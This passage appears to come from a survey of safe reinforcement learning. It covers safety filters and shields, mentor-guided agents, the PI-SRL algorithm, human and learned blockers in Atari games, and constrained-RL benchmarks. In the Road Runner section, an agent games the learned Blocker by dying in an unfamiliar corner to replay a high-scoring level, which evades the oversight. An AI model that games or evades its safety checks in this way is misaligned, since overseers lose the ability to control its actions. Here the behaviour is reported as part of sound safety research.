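Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. They divided the number of successes during training by the number of violations, after adding one to each. In simulation, this ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as for the next best method, and on the robot it was 3 times as high. Most of the competing methods used the same risk estimate to train a single policy for both performance and safety, so the result supports using a separate policy for each. However,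 the ratio can exaggerate differences when violations are rare, since going from three violations to one doubles it.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The risk estimate had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation. In one task, pulling a block out from among others without toppling them, the recovery policy worked much better when it planned with a learned model of the dynamics. The researchers supplied 20,000 recorded transitions for this task, but 1,000 were enough for good performance.

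### What a guarantee requires

A filter can guarantee safety only if its model includes everything the real system might do, though the model can be much simpler than the system. A less precise model makes the filter block more actions, and an overly cautious filter may never let a parked car pull out. The filter also needs an estimate of the current state with a known limit on its error, so a guarantee for a self-driving car has to cover its cameras and other sensors.

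A filter that blocks dangerous actions must always have a safe action to allow. Krasowski and colleagues show that it will if the system starts in a state with a verified action and every verified action leads only to states that also have a verified action. No filter can fully guarantee safety in traffic, because another driver may hit a stationary car. Engineers therefore often settle for a weaker guarantee, that their own vehicle will not be at fault in a collision.

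Checks must also be frequent enough. The proof for barrier functions assumes continuous checking, but a computer checks at intervals and holds the action constant in between. Suppose the robot always moves at the maximum speed allowed, which is 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres from the wall. With a check every second, its distance falls to 2 metres, then 1, then 0.5. With a check every three seconds, it hits the wall after two seconds. The interval here must be shorter than two seconds. If the rate were 2 per second, it would have to be shorter than half a second.

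Engineers can state these conditions for a verified filter and test them before the machine runs. Safety layers and recovery policies that rely on learned predictions offer no such conditions to test, and their errors are likely to be largest where data are scarce. Training can make this worse, because the learner will tend to find and repeat any dangerous, high-reward shortcut that the filter wrongly passes. A learned filter is most useful when some violations are acceptable and nobody has a good model.

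Probabilistic shields fall between the two. They block an action when its calculated risk is above a threshold, so they can be used when no action is perfectly safe. But, as with Lin and colleagues' survival rates, small risks at each step can add up to a large one over an episode. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) addresses how to guarantee probabilistic safety. Other recent work, including *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is on shields that adapt.

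### Which action should get the credit?

When a filter replaces an action, the learning algorithm needs a rule for which action to assign the resulting reward to. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner's Q-values all start at 0. It proposes to drive toward the stairs, the filter makes it move forward instead, and the reward is −1.

- Credit to the executed action: the robot updates its estimate for moving forward. The estimate for driving at the stairs stays at 0, which is soon higher than every other estimate, so the robot keeps proposing it.
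- Credit to the proposed action: driving at the stairs gets the same value as moving forward, because it has the same result. The robot has no reason to prefer either.
- Credit to the proposed action, with a penalty: driving at the stairs gets a lower value, and the robot learns to stop proposing it.

In Thananjeyan and colleagues' block task, the agent rarely succeeded unless outcomes were credited to the action it proposed rather than the replacement. When the proposed action is credited, the filter and the system together act as a new Markov decision process, in which a blocked action leads wherever its replacement leads. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the usual convergence proofs then still apply, as long as the rule for choosing replacements does not change over time. A recovery policy that is still learning does not meet this condition.

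A penalty does not always help. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid tasks, some agents could submit three actions in order of preference, and the shield carried out the first safe one. Only the agent that submitted three actions and received no penalty found the shortest route.

### A comparison of three filters

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of filtering actions. Replacement substitutes a randomly chosen safe action or a fail-safe one. Projection moves the action to the nearest safe one, as barrier functions and safety layers do. Masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions. The researchers used five learning algorithms, with ten runs each, on a simulated pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. All three filters used the same precomputed set of safe states.

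No filtered agent violated the safety requirement during or after training. Without a filter, two of the algorithms still had violation rates of about 95 per cent on the quadrotor after training. The filtered results confirm the theory, but they do not test how well the filters work when the model is wrong, because the simulated disturbances on the quadrotor stayed within the range that the filters assumed.

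On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average. Projection did worse, partly because it puts the system at the edge of what is safe, where few safe actions remain for the next step. Small numerical errors could also leave the projection problem without a solution. Masking worked well with a short list of actions. For continuous actions, the researchers' version allowed only a box of safe actions centred on the middle of the full range, which can exclude many other safe actions.

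Giving the proposed action the credit with a penalty worked best overall, and these agents even earned more than the unfiltered ones on average. But the best choice depended on the algorithm. The table gives the share of steps on which the replacement filter still had to step in after training on the quadrotor:

| Action that gets the credit | PPO, continuous actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Executed action | 86% | 7% |
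| Proposed action | 23% | 12% |
| Proposed action, with a penalty | 10% | 13% |

PPO assumes that its data come from its current policy, and crediting the outcome to an action that the policy did not choose breaks this assumption. TD3 does not have this problem because it can learn from actions chosen in any way.

### What happens if the filter is removed?

An agent can earn high rewards and never cause a violation while relying heavily on its filter. With the SAC algorithm, the projection filter was still changing about half of all actions after training, compared with about 5 per cent for random replacement. Even a low rate doesn't prove that the agent is safe without the filter, since one uncorrected action may cause a crash.

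The vacuum cleaner example suggests that the robot's behavior without the filter would depend on how it was trained. If the executed action had received the credit, the robot would drive at the stairs at the first opportunity, because it still gave that move the highest estimated value. The same could happen after masking, since the robot has never tried the masked actions and its estimates of their values may be wrong. If the proposed action had received the credit without a penalty, the robot would choose between the stairs and the forward move as if they were equally good. A penalty would make a fall much less likely, but only from squares where the robot had proposed the dangerous move often enough to learn from it.

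Alshiekh and colleagues therefore conclude that the shield must stay on after training, even if the agent was penalised for proposing unsafe actions. A robot that relies on a filter needs the filter's model, sensors and computing power for as long as it operates.

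## What can demonstrations and teachers add, and can an agent do without them?

If an agent has no information about which actions are dangerous, it has no basis for an action filter, and it cannot make up for this by exploring more cleverly. Suppose the agent faces two levers. In one world, the left lever destroys it and the right one earns a steady reward. In the other, the levers are swapped, and the agent cannot observe beforehand which world it is in. If it pulls the left lever with probability p, its chance of destruction is p in the first world and 1 − p in the second. These add up to 1, so the chance is at least one half in at least one of the worlds.

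If the agent may also stand still, it can stay safe in both worlds by doing so, but it will learn nothing about the levers, however long it runs.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and review how theorists avoid it. Most assume that the agent can recover from every error, for instance because someone resets it after each episode. Some judge the agent only from its present state onwards, so an agent that has already pulled the fatal lever counts as optimal because no action still open to it would do better. Others give the agent knowledge in advance, such as a policy known to be safe. A smaller group lets the agent ask for help.

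### Guarantees for agents that ask

The idealised agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, has a mentor who can choose actions on its behalf. The agent plans for the worst case among a set of world models. It builds this set by adding models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first three. If only the fourth predicts that an action is fatal, the agent overlooks the danger. With β = 0.99, it would consider all four.

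Such a pessimistic agent avoids anything new, so it needs the mentor to show it better behaviour. At each step it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while its probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that, with β set high enough, the agent will very probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind. For example, if a reactor has never melted down, the agent will very probably not cause the first meltdown, even if nobody has told it what a meltdown is. But the mentor might cause one, and the theorem does not cover any meltdowns after the first.

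The models the agent considers must include the true world and the mentor's policy, and the calculations are intractable in general. Plaut and colleagues also point out that the guarantee covers only performance from the agent's current situation onward. If the mentor's advice leads the agent into a trap, the agent still satisfies the guarantee by doing as well as anyone could inside the trap.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that tries to maximise its chance of getting through T steps without a catastrophe. They first prove that if the agent asks a mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks to zero as T grows, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe when T is large, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

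Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with an independently chosen safe action, so advice about one section doesn't help in any other. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, the agent has no advice for at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses wrongly on about 450,000 steps. Even if a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of getting through all the steps safely is only about 1 in 77,000.

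The agent can do much better under two further assumptions. One is local generalisation: an action the mentor recommended in a similar situation is almost as safe in the current one. The other is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn from examples if there were no danger. The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and adjusts the weights by asking the mentor at random moments. The agent normally follows a policy drawn according to these weights, but it asks first if the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor recommended the action that policy proposes. As T grows, both the share of steps on which the agent asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor shrink to zero. Unlike the map-based methods described earlier, this algorithm does not require the agent to know how fast safety changes with distance.

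However, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of variables n grows. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bounds over T steps are T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) for the number of questions and T^(−1/(2n+1)) for the extra risk. Over a million steps with one variable, these come to 100,000 questions and an extra risk of 0.01. With 12 variables, as in a simulated helicopter, they come to about 760,000 questions and an extra risk of 0.58. These are worst-case bounds, and an agent may need far less help in practice, but they are too weak to certify that a helicopter would be safe.

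The 2024 paper left open whether such an agent could also earn a high reward. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues showed that it can, under similar assumptions, in tasks with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. Earlier results of this kind covered only tasks with finitely many states, where the agent could eventually ask about every state.

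### What a teacher can supply

The simplest way practical methods use outside knowledge is to give the agent better starting values. If a designer sets the robot vacuum cleaner's Q-values for driving at the stairs to −100, the robot does not have to fall to learn to avoid them. García and Fernández report in their survey that good starting values greatly reduced collisions with obstacles in grid worlds. But these values do not stop random exploration, so an ε-greedy robot could still drive at the stairs by chance.

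A designer can also start from a complete policy. José Antonio Martín H. and Javier de Lope won the helicopter event of the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition by evolving a population of neural networks that initially included copies of crash-free teachers. They allowed only small changes to these copies. The competition measured performance after learning, but small changes also tend to limit crashes during learning.

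Demonstrations can supply a model as well as a policy. In Pieter Abbeel's work on helicopters, a teacher flew the task while the researchers recorded the states and actions. They fitted a model of the helicopter's dynamics to the recordings, used reinforcement learning to find a good policy in the model, and tested that policy on the real helicopter. The agent did its trial and error inside the model, where a crash did no harm. It could outperform the teacher by combining or refining manoeuvres that the teacher had flown imperfectly. However, the demonstrations contained little information about conditions the teacher had never encountered, so a policy that went far beyond the demonstrated flights could fail on the real helicopter.

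Other methods keep the teacher available during learning. In 1997, Jeffery Clouse proposed that the agent ask for advice when its highest and lowest Q-values in a state are close together, since it then has no clear preference. This works badly in mazes, where a wrong turn may add only a couple of steps. The Q-values then stay close even when they are correct, and the agent keeps asking about choices it has already learned. Later methods ask when the agent is in an unfamiliar state or when a classifier has low confidence about which action to choose.

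The teacher can also take the initiative. In one system that García and Fernández describe, a person watching a robot presses a joystick button to punish it, steers it to a suitable position and lets it continue learning. In another, the agent pauses for 1.5 seconds at each step so a person can send advice. Michael Rosenstein and Andrew Barto instead used a weighted average of the learner's and teacher's actions. However, if the teacher would pass an obstacle on the left and the learner on the right, the average may go straight into it.

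### PI-SRL, step by step

García and Fernández developed PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning) for larger systems. It uses an existing controller as the teacher, first copying the controller and then improving the copy.

The copy is a memory of cases, each consisting of a state and an action. In each new state, the agent finds the nearest stored state. If the distance is at most a threshold θ, the agent takes the stored action. Otherwise the state counts as unknown, the teacher acts, and the agent stores the teacher's action as a new case. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between consecutive states when the teacher is in control.

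Simply recording the teacher's actions works less well. In the helicopter task, the agent still crashed continually after storing 600,000 cases from 100 episodes. Each small copying error took it further from the teacher's path, until it reached states that the teacher had never visited. PI-SRL avoids this because the teacher takes over in those states, and it needed fewer than 50,000 cases.

In the second stage, the agent explores:

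1. In a known state, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the stored action. In an unknown state, the teacher acts.
2. After the episode, the agent compares the total reward with that of its best episode so far. If it falls short by more than 5 per cent, the agent learns nothing from the episode.
3. Otherwise, it replaces a stored action with the noisy one wherever the result was better than expected, and adds the teacher's actions in unknown states as new cases.
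4. If the memory is full, it deletes the cases it has used least.

The designer starts with a tiny σ and raises it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too great.

García and Fernández tested the algorithm on four simulated tasks. In the first, a car had to park in a garage behind an obstacle. The teacher took the long way round and earned an average reward of 4.75 per attempt. With noise of σ = 0.0009, the agent had no collisions but improved only slightly. With σ = 0.09, it found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle and averaged 6.1, but it collided in about 79 of 500 attempts. Raising σ tenfold from there caused more collisions and lowered the reward.

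The helicopter had to hover in wind, with 12 state variables and four controls. The table gives the average reward per episode, where values nearer to zero are better. Those for the learning methods cover 5,000 episodes of training:

| Method | Average reward | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's copy before exploration | −85,130 | none |
| PI-SRL, σ = 0.0009 | −36,020 | none |
| PI-SRL, σ = 0.009 | −15,140 | few |
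| Competition winner's method | −14,260 | many more |

The teacher itself scored −78,036. With σ = 0.0009, the agent therefore more than halved the teacher's penalty without a crash.

In the third task, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. At the noise level that earned the most reward, it failed 126 times in the first 4,000 attempts and 117 times in the next 8,000, so its failure rate fell by more than half. The reward was highest when the pole was upright and the cart was centred, so learning moved the agent away from danger. In the parking task, by contrast, the better route ran closer to the obstacle.

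Copying a teacher can lose performance that the agent then has to regain. In the fourth task, the business simulation in which moderate noise caused no bankruptcies, the teacher earned 5.24 million euros per episode, but the copy earned only 4.02 million before it began to explore.

PI-SRL treats risk as a step function of distance, with no risk up to θ and full risk beyond it. This can bring in the teacher too late, so García, Fernández and a colleague replaced the step with a smooth curve in a 2013 successor, PR-SRL. The probability of following the teacher now rises gradually as the agent approaches the threshold. If this probability is 30 per cent at each of five steps near the threshold, for example, the teacher has an 83 per cent chance of acting at least once.

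The new curve still measures unfamiliarity instead of danger. An agent may be in a very familiar state and still be one bad action from an accident, and García and Fernández suggest adding a mechanism to detect such situations.

### A human who can block actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee an agent playing three Atari games. The person watched the game slowed down and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The system replaced each blocked action with a safe one and penalized the agent.

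Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined some. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level.

After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, called the Blocker, on the person's decisions. It used the screen image to classify a proposed action as catastrophic or safe. They set its threshold low, so that it would block some safe actions to avoid missing a dangerous one. The Blocker then replaced the person, and the game ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours.

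Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, but with it they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when used with other agents, including an agent that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate deaths. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems (2018)* cites this work as training agents without a single catastrophe, but that is true only of Pong and Space Invaders.

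An earlier Road Runner Blocker had failed more badly. Dying at the right moment lets the agent replay part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found a way around it, which was to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably missed this because the corner looked unlike its training images. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

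Penalties without blocking did not work either. Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received a penalty for each catastrophe but could still cause one. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain, yet the catastrophes never stopped. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers turned off learning and random choice, the agent stopped attempting catastrophes. This suggests that it kept forgetting the danger as it learned other things, and had to experience it again.

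### What teachers cost

Human attention is the most obvious cost. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time needed to train a Blocker as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker must learn from, and ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would have taken 110 days. A safer agent is thus harder to learn from, because the person has to watch so much safe behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent has to explore many rooms, the researchers estimate that oversight would take at least a year.

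Robots can now learn more from each human intervention. *UniIntervene++ (2026)* describes HIL-SERL, which stores a person's corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. Another method, RLIF, gives the agent a negative reward whenever a person steps in, so it can learn even if the correction was poor. But in most such systems, a person still has to watch and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* proposes training a second agent to do this, with human takeover as a last resort.

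People are also inconsistent. García and Fernández note that the same teacher may step in in one situation but not in a very similar one, or may change their mind about what is risky while the agent is still learning. Two of the researchers labelled the Road Runner data, and the mistakes in those labels show how much inconsistency can matter.

A teacher does not have to be excellent, but learning from an unsafe one is harder. According to Plaut and colleagues, a 2019 proof by Vanessa Kosoy shows that an agent in an environment with finitely many states can approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. When García and Fernández started PI-SRL from a helicopter policy that crashed occasionally, it still learned to hover almost perfectly, but with more crashes along the way. When they started it from a policy that crashed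 in nearly every episode, it crashed more often still and settled on a worse policy.

A teacher that is safe in one setting may be unsafe in another. The parking agent learned its initial policy with steering noise that had a standard deviation of 0.1. When the researchers raised this to 0.3, the car collided repeatedly, even though the agent added no exploration noise of its own.

Finally, a teacher may notice danger too late. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. A self-driving car can make such mistakes too, for instance by entering a bend too fast.

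Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who would never carry out a complicated, disastrous sequence of actions may fail to recognise one when the agent begins it. In their design, the mentor therefore chooses actions only when asked, and the agent's pessimism has to keep it from starting such a sequence.

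## What do comparative tests show?

Researchers who propose a safe learning method usually also choose the tasks, rival methods and settings used to test it. A comparison is more informative when it tests many methods on the same tasks under the same cost limit. Hardly any such comparisons existed in 2015, and later ones mostly cover algorithms that limit expected cost.

### The evidence in 2015

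García and Fernández classified 30 entries, each a method or a small group of related papers. Of these, 21 were model-free, meaning the agent had no explicit model to predict the effects of its actions. Researchers had tried 12 entries only on problems with a small number of states and actions, such as grid worlds. Another nine had handled many or continuous states but only a few actions. The remaining nine had handled large numbers of both, as most real machines require.

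Researchers could not rank these methods by their results because they defined risk too differently to share a benchmark. García and Fernández therefore compared the families of methods with arguments instead of test results.

Methods that call on a teacher detected immediate danger from the start, and methods that change the objective optimised long-term risk, but no family did both. The survey suggested combining two existing ideas. An agent could ask for help in unfamiliar states while it learned its probability of reaching an error state, then rely on that estimate later. This was still a proposal in 2015.

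### Safety Gym and its successor

Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym as a shared test in 2019. It combines three simulated robots with three tasks. The robots are Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface, Car, which has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo, which walks on four legs. The tasks are to reach a series of goals, press the highlighted button among several, and push a box to a series of goals. The robot's surroundings can contain forbidden areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes in every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe route. Each pairing of robot and task has two constrained versions, one with more dangers, which makes 18 test environments.

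Each step with an unsafe contact has a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 per episode. To measure violations during training, they used the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. If the average training episode exactly meets the limit, the cost rate is 25/1,000 = 0.025. They acknowledge as a weakness that a run alternating between episodes with costs of 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25.

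The table gives their averages over the 18 environments, as fractions of the values for unconstrained PPO. TRPO is an older algorithm that, like PPO, keeps each update small.

| Method | Return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

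Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) earned the highest return of the three constrained methods, but its final policies were far over the limit. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that keeps to it, so the simple Lagrangian methods placed above CPO. This contradicted the tests in the original CPO paper, probably because CPO's approximations were too inaccurate for these harder tasks. The comparison also left out the learned failure predictor that the original paper had used as a safety margin.

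Even the best-performing methods, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, hardly did the task with Doggo, the hardest robot. They kept roughly to the limit, but their average returns were only 0.00 and 0.05 times the unconstrained value, respectively.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 Jiaming Ji and colleagues released a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, which added tasks with speed limits and tasks for several agents. It has become the most widely used benchmark for safe control of simulated robots, according to *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026). But its top speed on the computer used in that paper was only 3,000 to 20,000 simulated steps per second, depending on the task, which makes long training runs with many repetitions time-consuming.

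### Seven methods on eight tasks

CRAX, a benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, simulates up to about a million steps per second on a graphics processor. Their full comparison took two weeks, and they estimate it would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

In three of the eight tasks, which resemble Safety Gym's, a small round robot travels between goals, circles inside a boundary or pushes a block. In two others, a humanoid has to move forward under a speed limit or under a low ceiling. A six-legged spider has to walk with some of its feet off the ground. A two-legged walker has to step around danger zones, and a robot arm has to reach targets without crossing hazards. Each task has three levels of difficulty.

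Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe methods and plain PPO for 500 million steps on every task and level, with ten runs for each combination, each using a different random seed. The cost limit was 25 per episode, and they called a method safe on a task if its final policy's average cost was below that limit. The safe method with the highest return won the task. The last column of the table is recalculated from their detailed results with a safety threshold of 27 instead of 25.

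| Method | Wins out of 24 | Safe (cost below 25) | Cost below 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 2 | 12% | 12% |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 100% |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| Sauté RL | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 88% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 96% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 88% |

PPO-Lagrangian was the safest method but seldom had the best return, partly because it kept its cost well below the limit. On the second level of the goal task, it had an average cost of 7.3 and a return of 16.7, while P3O had an average cost of 23.4 and a return of 64.1.

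P3O had the most wins, and its safety rate of 71 per cent makes it look worse than it is. In the seven cases that counted as unsafe, its average cost was between 25.2 and 29.0. Methods that aim to use the whole budget will often slightly exceed it, and under a strict threshold they count as unsafe just as plain PPO does, although PPO's cost on the humanoid's speed-limit task was over 1,000. With a threshold of 27, every policy trained with the PID multiplier would have passed.

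Some of the wins also mean little. On the hardest level of the spider task, a return of 0.1 was enough for P3O to win, because all the safe methods had practically stopped walking. On the easiest level of the walker task, its return was 2 per cent higher than PPO-Lagrangian's, a difference much smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

The fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost worked less often on harder levels, as the theory of constrained problems would suggest. It kept PPO safe on 88 per cent of the easiest tasks, but on only 38 per cent at the second level and 25 per cent at the third. FOCOPS did well on navigation and reaching but badly on walking. On the easiest spider task its return was 0.4, compared with about 16 for PPO-Lagrangian and P3O. It still counted as safe there, because a spider that stays still rarely violates a constraint on its feet.

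### Violations on the way to a safe policy

The final scores leave out what happened during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured this for four methods on the easiest level, by how far the average cost Ĉ exceeded the limit d over the whole of training:

Cumulative violation = average over training of max(Ĉ − d, 0) / d

Suppose the cost limit is 25, and the cost is 75 for the first fifth of training and 20 after that. The cost exceeds the limit by 50 for a fifth of training, which averages to 10 over the whole run, so the cumulative violation is 10/25 = 0.4.

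P3O learned fastest, but it also had the highest cumulative violation on every task except circling. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, its average excess was larger than the budget itself, probably because its penalty started at only 0.01 and grew by a tenth at a time. The PID multiplier produced smaller violations than the ordinary multiplier on every task where either exceeded the limit, as its inventors intended. On the speed-limit task, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit during training, although all four met it at the end.

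Even plain PPO stayed under the limit on the easiest versions of two of the eight tasks, low-ceiling and walker, so the methods' results there differed only in return.

Safety Gym's cost rate is the same for the two runs, but the cumulative violation is 0.5 for the run that alternates between 0 and 50 and 0 for the steady one. The cumulative violation is also 0 for a run with 24 unsafe steps in every episode. The cost rate would show those steps, so reporting both measures covers both cases.

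### Camera images, seeds and settings

In the main comparison, the agents received exact readings of their joints and their distances to goals and hazards. A robot in a home or on a road would often have to rely on cameras, so Tomilin and colleagues retrained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on images of 64 by 64 pixels. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy, not even plain PPO. On the other three, every method earned less return with a camera on the robot than with the exact readings, and less still with a camera outside it. The constrained methods also had more trouble keeping to the cost limit.

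The researchers also measured how many repetitions are needed for a reliable comparison by training every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level. With two seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended on average about 90 per cent of the mean to either side. This fell to 40 per cent with three seeds and 22 per cent with five, then shrank only slowly as more were added. Using few seeds can also make results look more certain than they are. On the pushing and reaching tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Ray and colleagues used three seeds per task, though averaging over 18 environments removes some of the noise.

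More seeds do not help if the settings favour one method. PPO has a setting called the clip, which controls how much an update may change the probability of an action, and which has nothing to do with safety. The main comparison used a clip of 0.3, a value that other researchers had chosen for walking tasks without constraints. Tomilin and colleagues then tried other values on the easiest pushing task, with three seeds and 300 million steps:

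| Method | Return with clip 0.3 | Return with clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 31.4 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 |
| FOCOPS (does not use the clip) | 50.3 | 50.3 |

FOCOPS went from first place to last, while all the costs stayed within one unit of the limit. Changing one of FOCOPS's settings raised its return to 71.2 in a longer run, which would still have left it last. The returns of about 81 are higher than the 64.5 that plain PPO, which had no cost limit, earned in the main comparison. Much of the difference between methods on this task therefore came from how well the underlying algorithm learned rather than how it handled cost.

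Sauté RL's poor score may have a similar cause. It applies a discount to the remaining budget. With one discount value, it did not keep to the limit, and with another, it did, but its reward was near zero or negative. The comparison also leaves out model-based methods, action filters and teachers, so it cannot show how constraints compare with the other families.

### Problems from industry

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested safe methods on nine planning problems from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run plants, power grids and supply chains. In one, the agent decides which power stations to switch on during the next 24 hours. In others, it manages stock, blends chemicals or schedules factory batches. Cost here records broken constraints, such as an overfull tank or a machine assigned to two jobs.

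These problems have an advantage over robot tasks, because a conventional optimisation program can calculate the best return possible without violating any constraint. The researchers considered a problem reasonably solved if an algorithm came within 35 per cent of that return and kept its cost below 25.

The tests covered CPO, CRPO, P3O, FOCOPS and four Lagrangian methods. At least one algorithm reached this standard in five of the eight case studies discussed in detail: stock management, power-station scheduling, grid storage, and two versions of maintenance planning, one with random breakdowns. No algorithm reached it in chemical blending or either version of batch scheduling, although the batch problems had only three tasks and three pieces of equipment.

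Ramanujam and colleagues attribute these failures to the structure of the problems. A robot that steers slightly differently usually ends up in a slightly different place, but a slightly larger batch in a factory schedule may use up material that a later step needs and make the whole plan impossible. Policy gradients are a poor guide when small changes have abrupt effects, and the penalty for a broken constraint may arrive many steps after the mistake.

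TRPO-Lagrangian did best overall. It met the cost limit in five of the eight case studies, more than any other method, and had the best balance of return and cost in three. But two of those three were the batch-scheduling problems that no method solved. P3O, which had the most wins on CRAX, did not reasonably solve any of the eight. A method's ranking on simulated robots is therefore weak evidence of how well it will suit a factory.

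Some algorithms also performed differently in the final test than at the end of training. The researchers flagged gaps of more than 100 that also exceeded 30 per cent. P3O and FOCOPS had cost gaps this large in both versions of maintenance planning. A gap of 100 is four times the cost limit, so a method's cost at the end of training may not show whether its finished policy is safe.

For most of these problems, an operator with an accurate model could use the optimisation program instead of reinforcement learning. Learning would be more useful where demand, prices or breakdowns are hard to predict, but only one of the eight case studies included such uncertainty.

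### When the limit is zero

A limit of 25 unsafe steps makes sense for wear on a machine, but not for collisions with people. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) sets the limit to zero and compares a new algorithm with ten others on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. For the navigation tasks, it uses the versions with the most hazards. Each method trained for 20 million steps with five seeds.

A cost limit of zero causes problems for existing methods. Cost is never negative, so it can never fall below the limit, and a Lagrange multiplier can only rise. If the multiplier starts low, the agent stays unsafe for a long time, and once it is high, the agent remains overcautious. CPO spends much of its training on recovery steps, which ignore the reward. For example, if a robot has to pass through a narrow doorway to reach its goal, the fastest way to lower the cost may be to stop approaching the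 doorway instead of learning to pass carefully, and then the robot never learns to get through.

SB-TRPO instead requires each update to achieve a fixed share (75 per cent in the main tests) of the largest cost reduction possible in one small step, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the return. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to zero cost and the best return possible at that cost, provided that the task has finitely many states and actions and some policy has zero cost. The proof does not cover the practical version, which relies on estimated gradients.

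The tests measure the share of episodes with no violation and the "safe reward", which is the average return with every unsafe episode counted as 0. The table gives results for a Point robot that has to reach goals. The last column is the average cost divided by the share of unsafe episodes.

| Method | Average return | Average cost | Episodes with no violation | Safe reward | Cost per unsafe episode |
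|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 1.6 | about 56 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | 0.09 | about 81 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | −1.3 | about 66 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% | 2.2 | about 133 |

CPO's negative return means the robot tended to move away from its goals. Of these four, only SB-TRPO both did a useful amount of the task and avoided violations in more than half of its episodes. On three easier tasks (two with speed limits and one in which a car drives in a circle), it had no violations in at least 98 per cent of episodes.

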